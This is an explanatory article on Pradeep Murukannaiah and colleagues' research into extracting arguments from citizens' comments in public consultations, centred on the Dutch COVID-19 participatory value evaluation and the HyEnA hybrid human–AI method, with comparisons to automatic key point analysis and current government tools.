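# Pradeep Murukannaiah's work on extracting arguments and values from public consultations

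## The problem of reading thousands of citizens' opinions

In a public consultation, a government asks citizens for their views before it decides on a policy. Online tools let tens of thousands of people take part, and many of them explain their views in their own words. A computer can count ticked boxes in seconds, but free-text comments take far longer because somebody has to read each one, work out what reason it gives, and notice when two people give the same reason in different words.

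Pradeep Murukannaiah, a computer scientist and associate professor in the Interactive Intelligence group at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, studies how people and software can share this work. Murukannaiah's stated aim is to support public dialogue and decision making on complex issues such as climate change. Murukannaiah wrote most of the relevant studies with other researchers, and co-supervised Michiel van der Meer's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Opinion Diversity through Hybrid Intelligence* (2025).

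### The Dutch COVID-19 consultation

Much of this research uses comments from a Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), an online consultation in which citizens choose among policy options, or divide points among them, and explain their choices in writing. The method puts participants in the position of a policymaker with limited means. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) gives the example of a government with 20 million euros considering four policies that cost 5, 10, 15 and 20 million. A participant sees the costs and effects and recommends a set of policies that fits the budget, or none, whereas in an ordinary opinion poll the same person could favour all four.

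In spring 2020 Mouter and his co-authors used a PVE to ask how the Dutch government should relax its lockdown between 20 May and 20 July. Participants saw eight options, including allowing visitors in nursing homes, lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces, and reopening the "contact professions", such as osteopathy and tattooing. Each option increased the pressure on the health care system by a stated percentage, and participants could not recommend a set that increased it by more than 50% in total. They also saw estimates of deaths, lasting injuries and lost household income. The researchers varied these figures from person to person, which let them infer from the choices how much weight people gave to each effect. They estimated, for instance, that participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as highly as preventing 168 deaths among people over 70.

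After choosing, participants wrote down their reasons. They then named the options that the government should not consider and explained why. Each written comment for or against an option is an "opinion" in the later studies. An open website drew 26,293 participants, and a survey panel selected to match the adult population in age and gender added 3,358. Together they wrote more than 100,000 comments.

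The researchers had less than a month for the whole project. They began the design on 9 April, collected answers from 29 April to 4 May, and delivered the final results on 6 May. That day, the government decided to reopen the contact professions first. Participants had recommended this option most often, but Mouter and colleagues do not know whether their results influenced the decision.

The researchers had too little time to read every comment, so they drew 3,000 participants at random and divided their comments among six annotators, people who read and label texts for a study. Later papers call these six "experts". Each annotator listed the arguments for and against every option until further comments added nothing new. One reached that point after 200 participants and another after 500. The six read comments from 2,237 people, equal to 7.5% of everyone who took part, or 8.5% of the number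 in the open consultation.

This stopping rule works well for common arguments and less well for rare ones. An even split would have given each annotator 500 participants, so the one who needed 500 may have stopped only because there were no more comments to read. The sample may also be too small to include rare arguments. If one participant in 600 makes a certain argument, a random sample of 2,237 people has about a 98% chance of including it. If one in 10,000 makes it, the chance falls to about 20%.

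Rare arguments can be the ones that policymakers have not yet heard. In a second round, three annotators counted how often each argument occurred in the comments of 600 participants. A few arguments were common and many were rare, a distribution with a "long tail". On reopening businesses, 187 people mentioned damage to the economy, an argument the researchers had expected. One person wrote that closing the economies of developed countries worsens poverty in developing ones, which Mouter and his co-authors had not come across in the media or in their meetings with policymakers.

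The researchers calculated that 10,000 participants would have been enough for the statistical estimates, but with the comments, the next one could always contain a new idea. Mouter and his colleagues called it "problematic" that they had left so many comments unread, because participants had praised the chance to explain themselves. They proposed using more annotators together with natural language processing, software that analyses human language.

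The difficulty also arose outside the pandemic. Utrecht University describes another PVE, in which more than 10,000 citizens advised the Dutch government on climate policy. Murukannaiah sees the PVE as "a platform for engaging humans in collective decisions of societal relevance" and wants to develop it into one where people and AI agents work together.

### What automatic methods can do

Argument mining uses software to identify and extract arguments in text. A program may separate comments that give a reason from those that do not, label each as for or against a proposal, or connect a claim to its premises. Labelling a comment as for or against can be hard because people may use negative words to support a proposal. For example, one participant in the COVID-19 consultation supported reopening the hospitality industry by writing that "the economic damage is too high".

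Even a perfect program of this kind could leave an official with thousands of separate arguments. Key point analysis condenses many comments into a few short key points and matches each comment to one of them, so a reader sees both the main arguments and how often people made them. *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a proposal to ban homeschooling. Of the arguments in favour, 61 matched the key point that mainstream schools are essential for developing social skills, and 20 matched the point that parents are not qualified as teachers.

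The same researchers tested whether such a short list can represent a large debate, using 7,000 arguments that crowd workers had written on 28 controversial topics. A professional debater who had not seen the arguments wrote up to seven key points for each side of each topic. Eight annotators then compared every argument with the key points, and a match counted if at least 60% of them agreed on it. The key points covered 72.5% of the arguments. The annotators did not agree enough to classify another 22.8%, and the remaining 4.7% matched no key point.

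That is a strong result for a list written without seeing the arguments, but the material was tidier than most public comments. The crowd workers had written under strict length limits, and the researchers had filtered out low-quality arguments. They also dropped from the final dataset every key point with fewer than three matching arguments, 135 out of 378. That rule is reasonable for training a model, but in a consultation it would discard many of the points that only a few citizens raise.

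Later that year, Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, automated the remaining step. Their software picks suitable comments as candidate key points, and a trained model matches the other comments to them. They reported performance comparable to a human expert's.

*A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (van der Meer, Liscio et al., 2024), which Murukannaiah co-authored, argues that automatic methods have three weaknesses when applied to citizens' texts. The first is their need for training data. A model trained on one subject tends to do worse on another, so each new consultation may require many hand-labelled examples from its own domain. Language models pretrained on large amounts of general text reduce this need but, according to the paper, do not remove it.

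The evidence on this point is mixed. Bar-Haim, Kantor and their co-authors obtained promising results on municipal surveys with models trained only on public collections of arguments. More recently, researchers have begun to replace training with written instructions. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), the prompt contains the text of a proposed regulation and asks a language model for each public comment's position, its main argument in one or two words, and a one-sentence explanation. This approach needs no labelled training set, but people still have to check the answers.

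Argument mining programs also often fail to detect when two arguments make the same point, so policymakers have to merge them by hand. Labelling comments one at a time does not solve this, because the same concern can receive a different label in each comment. Key point analysis does address the problem, but Van der Meer and his co-authors object that the key points in the original dataset came from a few skilled debaters. Their idea of the main arguments may differ from the public's, and consultations are held partly to correct for such differences.

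Minority opinions remain a weakness. A small labelled sample contains many examples of popular arguments and few or none of unusual ones, so a model trained on it will favour the popular ones. Larger and newer models still have this problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which 18 language models summarised 3,000 opinions from people in the United States. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. They were scored by a smaller model trained on human ratings, whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human judgments, though the best general-purpose model in the comparison reached about 0.20.

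### Discussion among thousands of people

Participants in a PVE write alone, but other online platforms let citizens answer one another, which adds the problem of keeping a very large discussion orderly and fair. *Reason against the machine?* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2022) reviews 85 publications on the design of platforms for mass online deliberation, or reasoned discussion among large numbers of people. Murukannaiah worked on the literature review and results section with Ruth Shortall, Anatol Itten and van der Meer. Shortall and Itten were the main writers of the introduction and discussion, and Catholijn Jonker supervised.

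Argument support was the most common specific topic, with 18 publications. Argument-support tools typically arrange a debate as a map of issues, positions and arguments, so that a newcomer can see what others have said. The maps take time to learn, and studies in the review found that this reduced mutual understanding and made the platforms seem harder to use. In one trial, users needed a lot of help from moderators to fit their ideas into the map, and they moved their ordinary conversations elsewhere. Some designers have therefore placed a normal comment section beside the map.

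Facilitation came next, with 16 publications. The reviewers cite an estimate that a discussion needs one human moderator for every 20 users. At that rate, the open COVID-19 consultation would have needed about 1,300 moderators. Software can manage a speaking queue, flag abuse, summarise the discussion or ask people to justify their claims. Critics reply that software lacks the discretion a good moderator uses to draw in hesitant participants, and that its designers, rather than the citizens, decide what counts as good discussion. The reviewers considered complete automation infeasible, though they were writing before the current generation of language models.

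Seven publications examined gamification, the use of points, badges and similar rewards. In a study of an online community for Australian welfare recipients, badges increased reading and commenting. But rewards can also distort a debate. Other research found that comments with an early up-vote ended with ratings 25% higher, whatever their quality. Anonymity allows people to state unpopular views and hides their gender, age and race, but it can weaken accountability and civility. Much of this evidence comes from individual case studies, with few direct comparisons between designs, so it doesn't support a general ranking of the features.

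The reviewers' main warning is about the people designers test these platforms on. Of 61 design case studies, about half gave little or no description of their users. Only 13 reported gender balance, and in nine of those, women were less than half of the group. Three reported race or ethnicity. Where studies did give details, the users were mostly young, male, Western and university-educated. A tool that works well for such a group can still put off people who are less used to formal argument or who prefer to tell a personal story. The reviewers also found very little discussion of bias in the algorithms, even though designers often present automation as a remedy for the bias of human moderators. The reviewers recommend involving the intended users in the design.

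A PVE avoids some of these difficulties because participants cannot interrupt or outtalk each other, but they may still not represent the population. Highly educated people, for example, were over-represented in the COVID-19 consultation. Mouter and his co-authors corrected for this by giving some participants' choices more weight, and the recommended set of measures stayed the same, but reweighting cannot add arguments that no participant wrote down.

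### Dividing the work

In a hybrid intelligence system, people and AI each do the part of a task that they do better. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata et al., 2020) adds that the machine should extend human abilities instead of replacing them, and that the combination should achieve what neither could alone. This suggests using software to search a large collection of citizens' comments and people to interpret what it finds.

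Human effort is the main constraint, so such a system has to use it carefully. Active learning trains a model by choosing which examples people should label next, usually those expected to improve the model most. HyEnA (Hybrid Extraction of Arguments), the method that van der Meer, Murukannaiah and their co-authors built for the COVID-19 comments, follows a similar principle. Its software selects varied opinions for crowd workers to read, and later asks them to compare only the most informative pairs of arguments.

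## How HyEnA extracts key arguments

HyEnA has three phases. In the annotation phase, people read a small, varied set of opinions and write down the arguments they find. In the consolidation phase, other people compare these arguments two at a time, and software uses their answers to sort the arguments into groups. In the selection phase, a language model writes one key argument for each group. Van der Meer, Liscio and their colleagues introduced the first two phases in *HyEnA* (2022). In that version, experts picked a representative argument for each group by hand. They added the automatic selection phase in 2024.

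### The comments and the annotators

The researchers tried the method on comments about three policy options from the COVID-19 consultation. They treated the comments on each option as a separate collection, or corpus, and named it after a word in the option:

- YOUNG: 13,400 opinions on letting young people come together in small groups without keeping 1.5 metres apart, 66% of them in favour.
- IMMUNE: 10,567 opinions on lifting all restrictions for people who are immune, 17% in favour.
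- REOPEN: 12,814 opinions on reopening the hospitality and entertainment industry, 55% in favour.

Van der Meer and colleagues picked these options because the balance between support and opposition differed widely among them. The participants had written in Dutch, and the researchers used Microsoft's Azure service to translate the comments into English so they could recruit annotators from many countries. Annotators could report unclear translations. Out of 51 opinions, they reported an average of six in YOUNG, seven in IMMUNE and two in REOPEN. The number of errors may be higher, since someone who reads only the English cannot spot a translation that sounds fine but changes the meaning.

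The annotators were crowd workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the 2024 paper, there were 378 of them, including those who later evaluated the results. They had to be fluent in English but did not have to live in the Netherlands. Their average age was 29. Before starting, each worker practised on three or four items about an invented policy until they got every answer right.

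### Annotation: finding arguments in the opinions

Nobody can read 13,400 opinions in an hour, so software chooses which ones each annotator sees. It first turns every opinion into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The numbers work like coordinates, placing opinions with similar meanings close together. For example, "the pubs will go bankrupt" lies near "the economic damage is too high" and far from "children need their friends".

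The software chooses the first opinion at random. For each of the next 50, it uses farthest-first traversal to find the five opinions farthest from everything the annotator has read or written so far. The standard form of this technique measures the distance to the nearest earlier point, so an opinion that closely resembles even one earlier text ranks low. A second model, trained to rate the quality of arguments, then picks the clearest of the five.

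The distance and quality steps make up for each other's weaknesses. Selecting by distance alone would often pick gibberish and off-topic remarks, because they resemble nothing else. If quality were the only criterion, the selection could include many well-written versions of the same popular argument. The quality model may disadvantage people who write awkwardly, although it only chooses among five opinions at a time.

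The annotator first decides whether the opinion contains an argument, and skips it if it doesn't. If it does, the annotator checks whether the argument is already on their own list and, if not, adds it as a short statement that makes sense by itself. The annotator also records whether the argument is for or against the policy. The software suggests an answer, which is easy here because the consultation asked for reasons for and against separately.

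Five annotators for each corpus read 51 opinions each, for a total of 765 of the 36,781 opinions, or about 2%. On average, an annotator skipped 28 opinions, added 15 arguments, and marked 10 arguments as already listed. These add up to slightly more than 51, probably because some opinions contain several arguments. Van der Meer and his co-authors conclude from the few repeats that the sampling finds diverse opinions, and from the number of skips that the quality model filters out noise. Both conclusions are plausible, but no annotators read a purely random selection for comparison, so the size of either benefit is unknown.

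One parent in YOUNG wrote that "our daughter misses her friends so much" and that she really needed the change. The annotator turned this into "Positive for the psychological health of children". Only 6% of that wording comes from the comment. The annotator had to work out why missing friends matters and extend the point from one daughter to children in general. A method that copies sentences from comments cannot do this. The annotators usually rephrased what they read, and copied text made up more than half of the wording in only 22% of the arguments. Rephrasing also leaves room for the annotator's own interpretation, which is one reason for the consolidation phase.

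Before that phase begins, the arguments need topic labels. Software called BERTopic grouped the opinions in each corpus by topic and described each topic with typical words, such as "schools reopen education students". It found between 56 and 72 topics per corpus. Van der Meer and Liscio reviewed the 15 most frequent ones, removed duplicates and unclear topics, and kept 12 to 14. Five workers from a new crowd then marked which topics fitted each argument.

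### Consolidation: finding arguments that make the same point

Annotators who work separately often write the same argument in different words. The five people who read YOUNG produced 90 arguments in total. Comparing every pair would take 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 comparisons, so the software tries to work out which pairs people need to see.

HyEnA gives each pair of arguments two similarity scores. The first is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is highest when the embeddings point in the same direction. The second is one divided by the distance between their topic labels, which are lists of workers' votes for each topic. For example, if the votes across three topics are (5, 0, 1) for one argument and (4, 0, 1) for another, the distance is 1 and so is the score. A third argument with votes (0, 5, 0) is about 7.1 away from the first, so that pair scores only 0.14.

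The software then ranks one pair above another if the first scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. A pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 therefore ranks above a pair with 0.6 and 0.3. A pair with 0.8 and 0.2 has no fixed order relative to the pair with 0.6 and 0.3, because each scores higher on one measure. This Pareto ordering avoids having to decide how much each score should count.

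HyEnA then uses POWER, an algorithm that other researchers developed to find database records that refer to the same thing. POWER divides the pairs into chains, each running from the least similar pair to the most similar. The answer should change from "different" to "similar" somewhere along each chain, and people only need to find that point.

In a chain of seven pairs, annotators first judge the fourth. If they find its two arguments similar, the software labels the fifth, sixth and seventh pairs as similar too, since those have higher scores. The annotators then judge the second pair. If they call it different, the software gives the first pair the same label, and only the third is left to judge. Labeling all seven pairs therefore takes three human decisions, and a chain of 100 pairs would need at most seven.

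In YOUNG, people judged 1,538 of the 4,005 pairs, a saving of 61.6%. The savings in IMMUNE and REOPEN were 59.1% and 59.8%.

The annotators judged whether the two arguments in each pair were "essentially bringing up the same point", in the words of van der Meer's thesis, and the majority answer counted. The published descriptions differ on how many people judged each pair. The number is seven in the main text of both papers, three in the overview of the experiment, and "up to seven" in the thesis. According to the supplement to *HyEnA*, as soon as a pair had three judgments, the software labelled any other pairs whose labels followed from it and opened the next one. Two annotators who agreed could therefore decide the label of a pair and many others in its chain.

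That matters because the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on these comparisons averaged 0.34 on a version of the kappa statistic, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For yes-or-no questions, this means that two annotators gave the same answer about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by coin-flipping. With three judges per pair, it would correspond to a unanimous answer on about half of the pairs and a two-to-one split on the rest. Agreement on the topic labels was much higher, at 0.81.

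Van der Meer and his co-authors suggest that annotators disagreed because the task was hard, they saw the arguments without much context, and people's backgrounds influence what they regard as the same point. They see the disagreement as evidence that such arguments are subtle, and therefore as a reason to involve people. It is also a reason to be cautious about the labels, because a different group of three might have reversed many of the split decisions, and the software would have passed the new answers along the chains. The damage from one mistake is limited to a single chain.

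Comparing pairs also took most of the annotators' time. Multiplying the number of annotators by their typical working time gives about 78 hours for the comparisons in all three corpora, against about 10 hours for reading the opinions. The workload would grow quickly in a larger project, because doubling the number of arguments roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The researchers suggest that future versions could use software to sort arguments into rough groups, then ask people to compare only arguments in the same group.

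### From pairs to groups

The pair labels do not yet give a list of groups, because two arguments that each resemble a third may not resemble each other. "Young people can study together again" resembles "young people want to see each other again", which resembles "young people's mental health will improve", yet the first argument is about education and the last about health. By contrast, when two database records describe the same customer and one of them matches a third, all three must match. *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins* (2014) uses this rule to save human work, skipping any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones, with little or no loss of quality.

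Such cases were common. In YOUNG, when one argument was labeled "similar" to two others, those two were labeled "similar" to each other only 34% of the time, compared with 42% in IMMUNE and 41% in REOPEN. (The 34% matches the agreement score only by coincidence.) Some of these conflicts reflect real differences in meaning, and others come from mistakes by people or software.

HyEnA treats the arguments as a network, linking any two labelled "similar", and uses a clustering algorithm to find groups with many links inside them. The researchers tried two standard algorithms with a range of settings and kept the result with the lowest error. A group's error is the share of its pairs labelled "different". For example, a group of four arguments has six pairs, so if two of those pairs are labelled "different", its error is one third.

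The researchers gave single-argument groups the maximum error of 1. Otherwise, the best solution would be to leave every argument by itself, since a group of one contains no conflicting pairs. The penalty keeps the final list short, but it may put unusual arguments in groups where they don't belong. Some still stayed separate, such as the argument in YOUNG that only sick people should stay at home, as with the regular flu.

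| Corpus | Arguments written | Possible pairs | Pairs judged by people | Final groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOUNG | 90 | 4,005 | 1,538 | 20 |
| IMMUNE | 64 | 2,016 | 824 | 14 |
| REOPEN | 69 | 2,346 | 940 | 18 |

The argument about children's psychological health was grouped with "Social contact is essential for development" and "Young people's mental health will improve", which fit well, but also with "Removes a lot of annoyance among the elderly", which is a different point. Other groups are less coherent. One in IMMUNE combines "Immunity has not been proven", a reason to oppose the policy, with "People who are immune are not dangerous to others", a reason to support it. In most groups only a small share of the arguments took the opposite side from the majority, but in the worst cases half did.

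### Selection: one key argument for each group

An official needs a single statement for each group. Van der Meer and his co-authors compared five ways of producing one:

- Random choice takes any argument from the group.
- The centroid method takes the argument whose embedding is, on average, closest to the others.
- The quality method takes the argument that the quality model from the annotation phase rates highest.
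- ChatGPT receives all the arguments in the group and writes a short summary.
- Llama, a smaller language model, does the same. The version they used had no training in following instructions.

The researchers first tested whether these methods could tell the groups apart. In 1,000 trials, a method received two arguments from one group and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. The centroid method's embeddings gave the right answer 64% of the time and ChatGPT 52%. Llama scored 31%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing, mainly because it tended to pick the same position in the list whatever the arguments were. The researchers left out the quality method because it cannot compare arguments with each other.

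These results suggest that the groups are somewhat coherent but far from clear-cut. The embeddings also had an advantage, because the software had used them to rank the pairs from which the groups were made.

In the second test, the researchers used BERTScore, which measures how similar texts are in meaning, to compare each method's chosen statement with the original opinions behind the group. Llama scored significantly lower than the others, and no method did considerably better on average than random choice. The researchers infer that the groups are coherent enough for almost any member to represent them. The mixed groups and the odd-one-out errors cast some doubt on that inference. BERTScore may instead be too coarse to distinguish a good summary from a mediocre one.

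The researchers chose ChatGPT because they cared more about avoiding bad summaries than about getting perfect ones. Methods that copy an existing argument sometimes scored very high but also produced the lowest scores, since one argument may represent a mixed group badly. The language models' worst results were better, and ChatGPT's typical score was higher than Llama's. Both models are now old, so we can infer little from the comparison about what current ones could do.

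A summary can still lose distinctions that matter for policy. One group in YOUNG contains arguments that young people are in little danger from the virus and less likely to pass it on. Van der Meer's thesis lists a key point that appears to summarise this group: young people have a low risk of getting infected and can therefore meet "with limited risk and potential profit". This key point leaves out the risk to other people, which a government would need to consider before relaxing the rules.

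### Why people do part of the work

The researchers give four principles for dividing the tasks between people and AI. People should read one another's opinions and do the tasks on which AI makes many errors. AI should do the routine work. Where several techniques are available, the choice should be based on a test designed for that task.

The researchers chose not to have a language model do everything, because it might invent arguments that nobody made or misrepresent marginalised groups. They also believe that summaries meant to inform policymakers need a range of human perspectives. HyEnA keeps a record of each step, so an official who doubts a key argument can trace it back to the original opinions. Catholijn Jonker, a co-author of both papers, told Leiden University (2025) that "automation should never be a goal in itself". Jonker added that an inclusive consultation also needs people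 to go door to door to reach those who lack digital skills, do not speak the language or distrust the government.

The first principle is also meant to benefit the readers. Van der Meer and his co-authors hope that reading other people's opinions encourages perspective-taking, the effort to see an issue as someone else sees it. Several annotators said they had gained sympathy for the concerns in the comments. The researchers suggest that the task could help citizens understand one another, but they did not measure annotators' attitudes before and after the task or compare them with a group that had not read the comments. The annotation phase involved only 15 people, all paid crowd workers, so it is unclear whether citizens would react the same way to the views of neighbours they disagree with.

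## How well HyEnA works, and whose arguments summaries miss

Van der Meer and colleagues compared HyEnA's list of arguments from the COVID-19 comments with two other lists for the same three policy options. One came from an automatic method, and the other from the six experts who had read a sample of the comments in 2020. The researchers used these comparisons because nobody has a complete list of the arguments in the comments to check HyEnA's output against.

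### Comparison with an automatic method

The automatic method was ArgKP, the HyEnA papers' name for the key point analysis software of Bar-Haim, Kantor and their co-authors. ArgKP filtered the opinions by length, form and predicted quality to select candidate key points. Its creators suggested selecting 20% of the opinions, but the HyEnA researchers selected about 10% because the higher share included overly specific candidates. ArgKP then linked each opinion to the best-matching candidate if the match score passed a threshold.

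They used three measures, the last of which they added in 2024:

- Coverage is the share of processed opinions that a method links to some key argument. HyEnA gets credit for an opinion if an annotator took an argument from it.
- Precision is the share of those links that human judges accept as correct. The researchers took opinions that both methods had linked, showed judges each opinion beside a method's key argument, and let the majority of seven decide.
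- Diversity is the number of key arguments divided by the number of opinions. It counts only opinions that both methods processed and key arguments with a correct link, so 12 such key arguments from 240 opinions would score 0.05.

ArgKP processed every opinion, while HyEnA's annotators read 765. On those 765, van der Meer and colleagues found an average coverage of 0.34 for HyEnA and 0.16 for ArgKP. Neither could come close to 1, because the annotators had skipped about half of the opinions. HyEnA also had higher precision (0.80 against 0.56), although ArgKP produced more key arguments, about 30 per option compared with 17. HyEnA's diversity was higher in all three corpora.

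ArgKP did much better when the researchers measured its coverage on the full corpora, and on IMMUNE it overtook HyEnA. Opponents of the IMMUNE option wrote 83% of the comments, and many of them repeated the same arguments. A method that recognises a few popular arguments can therefore cover a large share of the comments. HyEnA gains little from repetition because its software selects varied opinions.

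The shared opinions also gave HyEnA an advantage, because its software had chosen them and its annotators had written their arguments from them. ArgKP had to find key points for the whole corpus. Nobody matched HyEnA's key arguments with the other 36,000 opinions, so its coverage of the full consultation is unknown. The result is good evidence that ArgKP misses many less common arguments, but weaker evidence that HyEnA finds most of them. Officials also cannot use HyEnA to estimate how many citizens make each argument, because its sample is deliberately unrepresentative.

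Precision is a fairer comparison, though agreement between the judges was low (a kappa of 0.36), about the same as in the consolidation phase. They disagreed more on long opinions, perhaps because these contain several arguments. If all the pairs were equally hard, this level of agreement would mean that each judge gave the usual answer 80% of the time, while a majority of seven would give it about 97% of the time. Some pairs were probably much harder to judge, but random errors would affect both methods and are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

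The automatic selection phase slightly reduced precision, from 0.789 when people chose the statement for each group to 0.765 when ChatGPT wrote it. Most of the loss came from REOPEN, where precision fell from 0.739 to 0.641, while in YOUNG it rose from 0.787 to 0.816. Although the average changed little, many individual judgments changed, and agreement between the judgments of the same opinions before and after was only 0.255. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's statements are more general because they have to represent a whole group. This can make it harder for a judge to recognise one citizen's specific point, or easier to accept a loose match.

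### Comparison with the experts

HyEnA found 25 of the experts' 30 key arguments, missed five, and added ten that the experts did not have.

| Corpus | On both lists | Only on the experts' list | Only on HyEnA's list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YOUNG | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| IMMUNE | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| REOPEN | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 5 | 10 |

HyEnA missed some of the experts' arguments, including that reopening hospitality would help build herd immunity. It also found some that the experts had not, including that young people should be allowed to meet for the sake of their physical well-being. The researchers expect that HyEnA would find the missing arguments if its annotators read more opinions. They think the experts' random sample probably contained no comment about physical well-being, though an expert may have seen one and filed it under a broader heading.

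The results vary a lot between corpora, with four of the five misses in REOPEN and seven of the ten additions in YOUNG. The researchers ran HyEnA once per corpus, with five annotators each time, so some of this variation may be due to chance. The table contains only 35 HyEnA arguments, although the method produced 52 groups. Several groups probably matched the same expert argument, which would mean the consolidation phase left some duplicates.

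Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that HyEnA requires less human effort than the expert analysis, because its annotators read 765 opinions while the experts read an estimated 3,129. They calculated this estimate by multiplying the 2,237 participants in the experts' sample by 1.4, the average number of comments per participant on these three options.

This comparison leaves out the consolidation phase, in which three people judged each of 3,302 pairs of arguments, making about 9,900 judgments. Reading and comparing together took about 88 hours. At the annotators' reading pace, the experts would have needed less than half that time, about 41 hours, to read 3,129 opinions. The experts also had to combine their lists, so the true difference may be smaller, but HyEnA seems to reduce the amount of reading, not the total labour. It could still be faster in a crisis, because the comparisons are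 small tasks that many people can do at once, and 243 crowd workers shared them.

### Arguments that few people make

HyEnA's sampling is supposed to catch arguments that few people make. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several automatic methods handle such arguments, using three datasets. The ArgKP dataset contains crowd workers' arguments on debate topics and leaves out rarely matched key points. Perspectrum contains material from debate websites on 905 claims. The PVE dataset pairs COVID-19 opinions with the key arguments that HyEnA's judges had accepted as matching them. It is small, with about 200 opinions in the test.

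The researchers compared ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, summer 2023) with two systems built for key point analysis. IBM's Project Debater was trained on the ArgKP dataset, and SMatchToPR on both ArgKP and Perspectrum. In one test, each system produced key points, and in another, it matched arguments to key points already in the dataset.

ChatGPT did poorly at matching. The researchers scored matching by mean average precision, which approaches 1 when a system ranks the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. On the PVE data, ChatGPT scored 0.27, Project Debater 0.51 and the larger version of SMatchToPR 0.61. The scoring put ChatGPT at some disadvantage because it answered only yes or no, which the researchers converted to 1 or 0, while the other systems gave finer scores that are easier to rank. An answer in the wrong format also counted as "no match".

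ChatGPT was better at producing key points, but on the PVE data it scored highest when it saw only the policy option and none of the citizens' comments. When it saw the comments, it copied their informal style, which differed from the neutral wording of the reference list. This result reveals a weakness in the scoring, because a system that has read no comments cannot report what citizens think, yet it can score well by listing the arguments anyone would expect.

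To test performance on the long tail, the researchers repeated the matching test using only the key points with the fewest arguments, then gradually added more common ones. Performance was worse on the rare key points, mainly in ArgKP and Perspectrum, and ChatGPT did poorly on them in all three datasets. SMatchToPR's performance barely dropped on Perspectrum, perhaps because it had been trained on similar material.

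Rare arguments also tended to cover different subjects from common ones. In the PVE data, 64% of the noun phrases in the long tail did not occur in the more common arguments, compared with 40% in Perspectrum and 17% in ArgKP. The PVE figure may be high partly because the dataset is small. Still, the pattern suggests a summary without the long tail leaves out whole subjects, such as the effect of a lockdown on poverty in developing countries.

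The researchers also checked whether a system gave lower match scores to pairs that divided human annotators. If it did, officials could use the scores to choose which pairs people should check. But the correlation between match scores and annotators' agreement was close to zero on Perspectrum and at most 0.21 on the PVE data, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

### Choosing annotators as well as texts

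A majority vote also hides disagreement, because training a model on the winning label discards the labels of people who saw the text differently. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024), which Murukannaiah co-authored, introduces a method that tries to preserve these differences. The method chooses who should label each text as well as which text to label next, whereas ordinary active learning chooses only the text. The model is then trained to predict the spread of answers instead of a single correct one. The researchers took their idea of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society does the best it can for its worst-off members. Here, the worst-off are the annotators whose labels the model predicts least well.

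After picking a text, the software can choose an annotator at random or by one of three rules:

- It picks the person who has most often given the label that is rarest so far.
- It picks the person whose earlier texts differ most from the new one.
- It picks the person whose texts and labels are least like everyone else's.

The method worked best on DICES, a dataset in which about 73 people rated each of 990 chatbot conversations for safety. It needed up to 38% fewer labels than training on the full dataset. For the worst-off tenth of annotators, accuracy rose from 12.3 to 18.4 on a 100-point scale. Ordinary active learning saved almost no labels, because it collected every available rating for each conversation it chose.

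Picking annotators at random, without the selection rules, achieved most of this gain. It used 37% fewer labels and scored 16.7 for the worst-off group. The main benefit seems to come from asking one person at a time and spreading the questions over more texts. As training went on, two of the selection rules also made opinion look more divided than it was.

The other two datasets, on moral language in tweets and hate speech in social media comments, had only three or four labels per text. With so few people to choose from, the method had little or no advantage over ordinary active learning. All the experiments simulated asking people for labels by using labels already collected. Van der Meer and colleagues did not test the method on consultation comments. In HyEnA, the method might help choose who compares arguments, but only with a large and varied pool of people to ask.

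### Current language models

The ChatGPT results from 2023 are weak evidence of what language models can do now. Governments already use newer models on real consultations. The UK government's Consult tool finds themes in the responses and matches each response to the relevant themes. Think Digital Partners' *government built ai consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time.

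Other evaluations had similar results. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits, and Consult's choices were closer to the reviewers' than the reviewers' were to one another. French, Ryall and colleagues' *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult scored 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong themes, and it ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did. The Department for Transport's *AI consultation analysis tool CAT evaluation* covers a different system, which has analysed 200,000 responses and saves an estimated 50–70% of the cost.

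These agreement figures may overstate the tools' accuracy, since a reviewer who sees the software's answer first may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. The Department for Transport therefore also ran a blind comparison with human analysis. A more basic limitation is that common themes dominate both average agreement and theme rankings, so a tool could do very well on these measures and still miss a point that five people made.

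*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examines this problem directly, using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. For two of its questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

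The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The average gap for these opinions was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Groups picked at random differed by no more than 0.002, so the bias is small but probably real. The people who expressed unusual opinions hardly overlapped with those who felt alone in their view, so a check for one group would miss most of the other.

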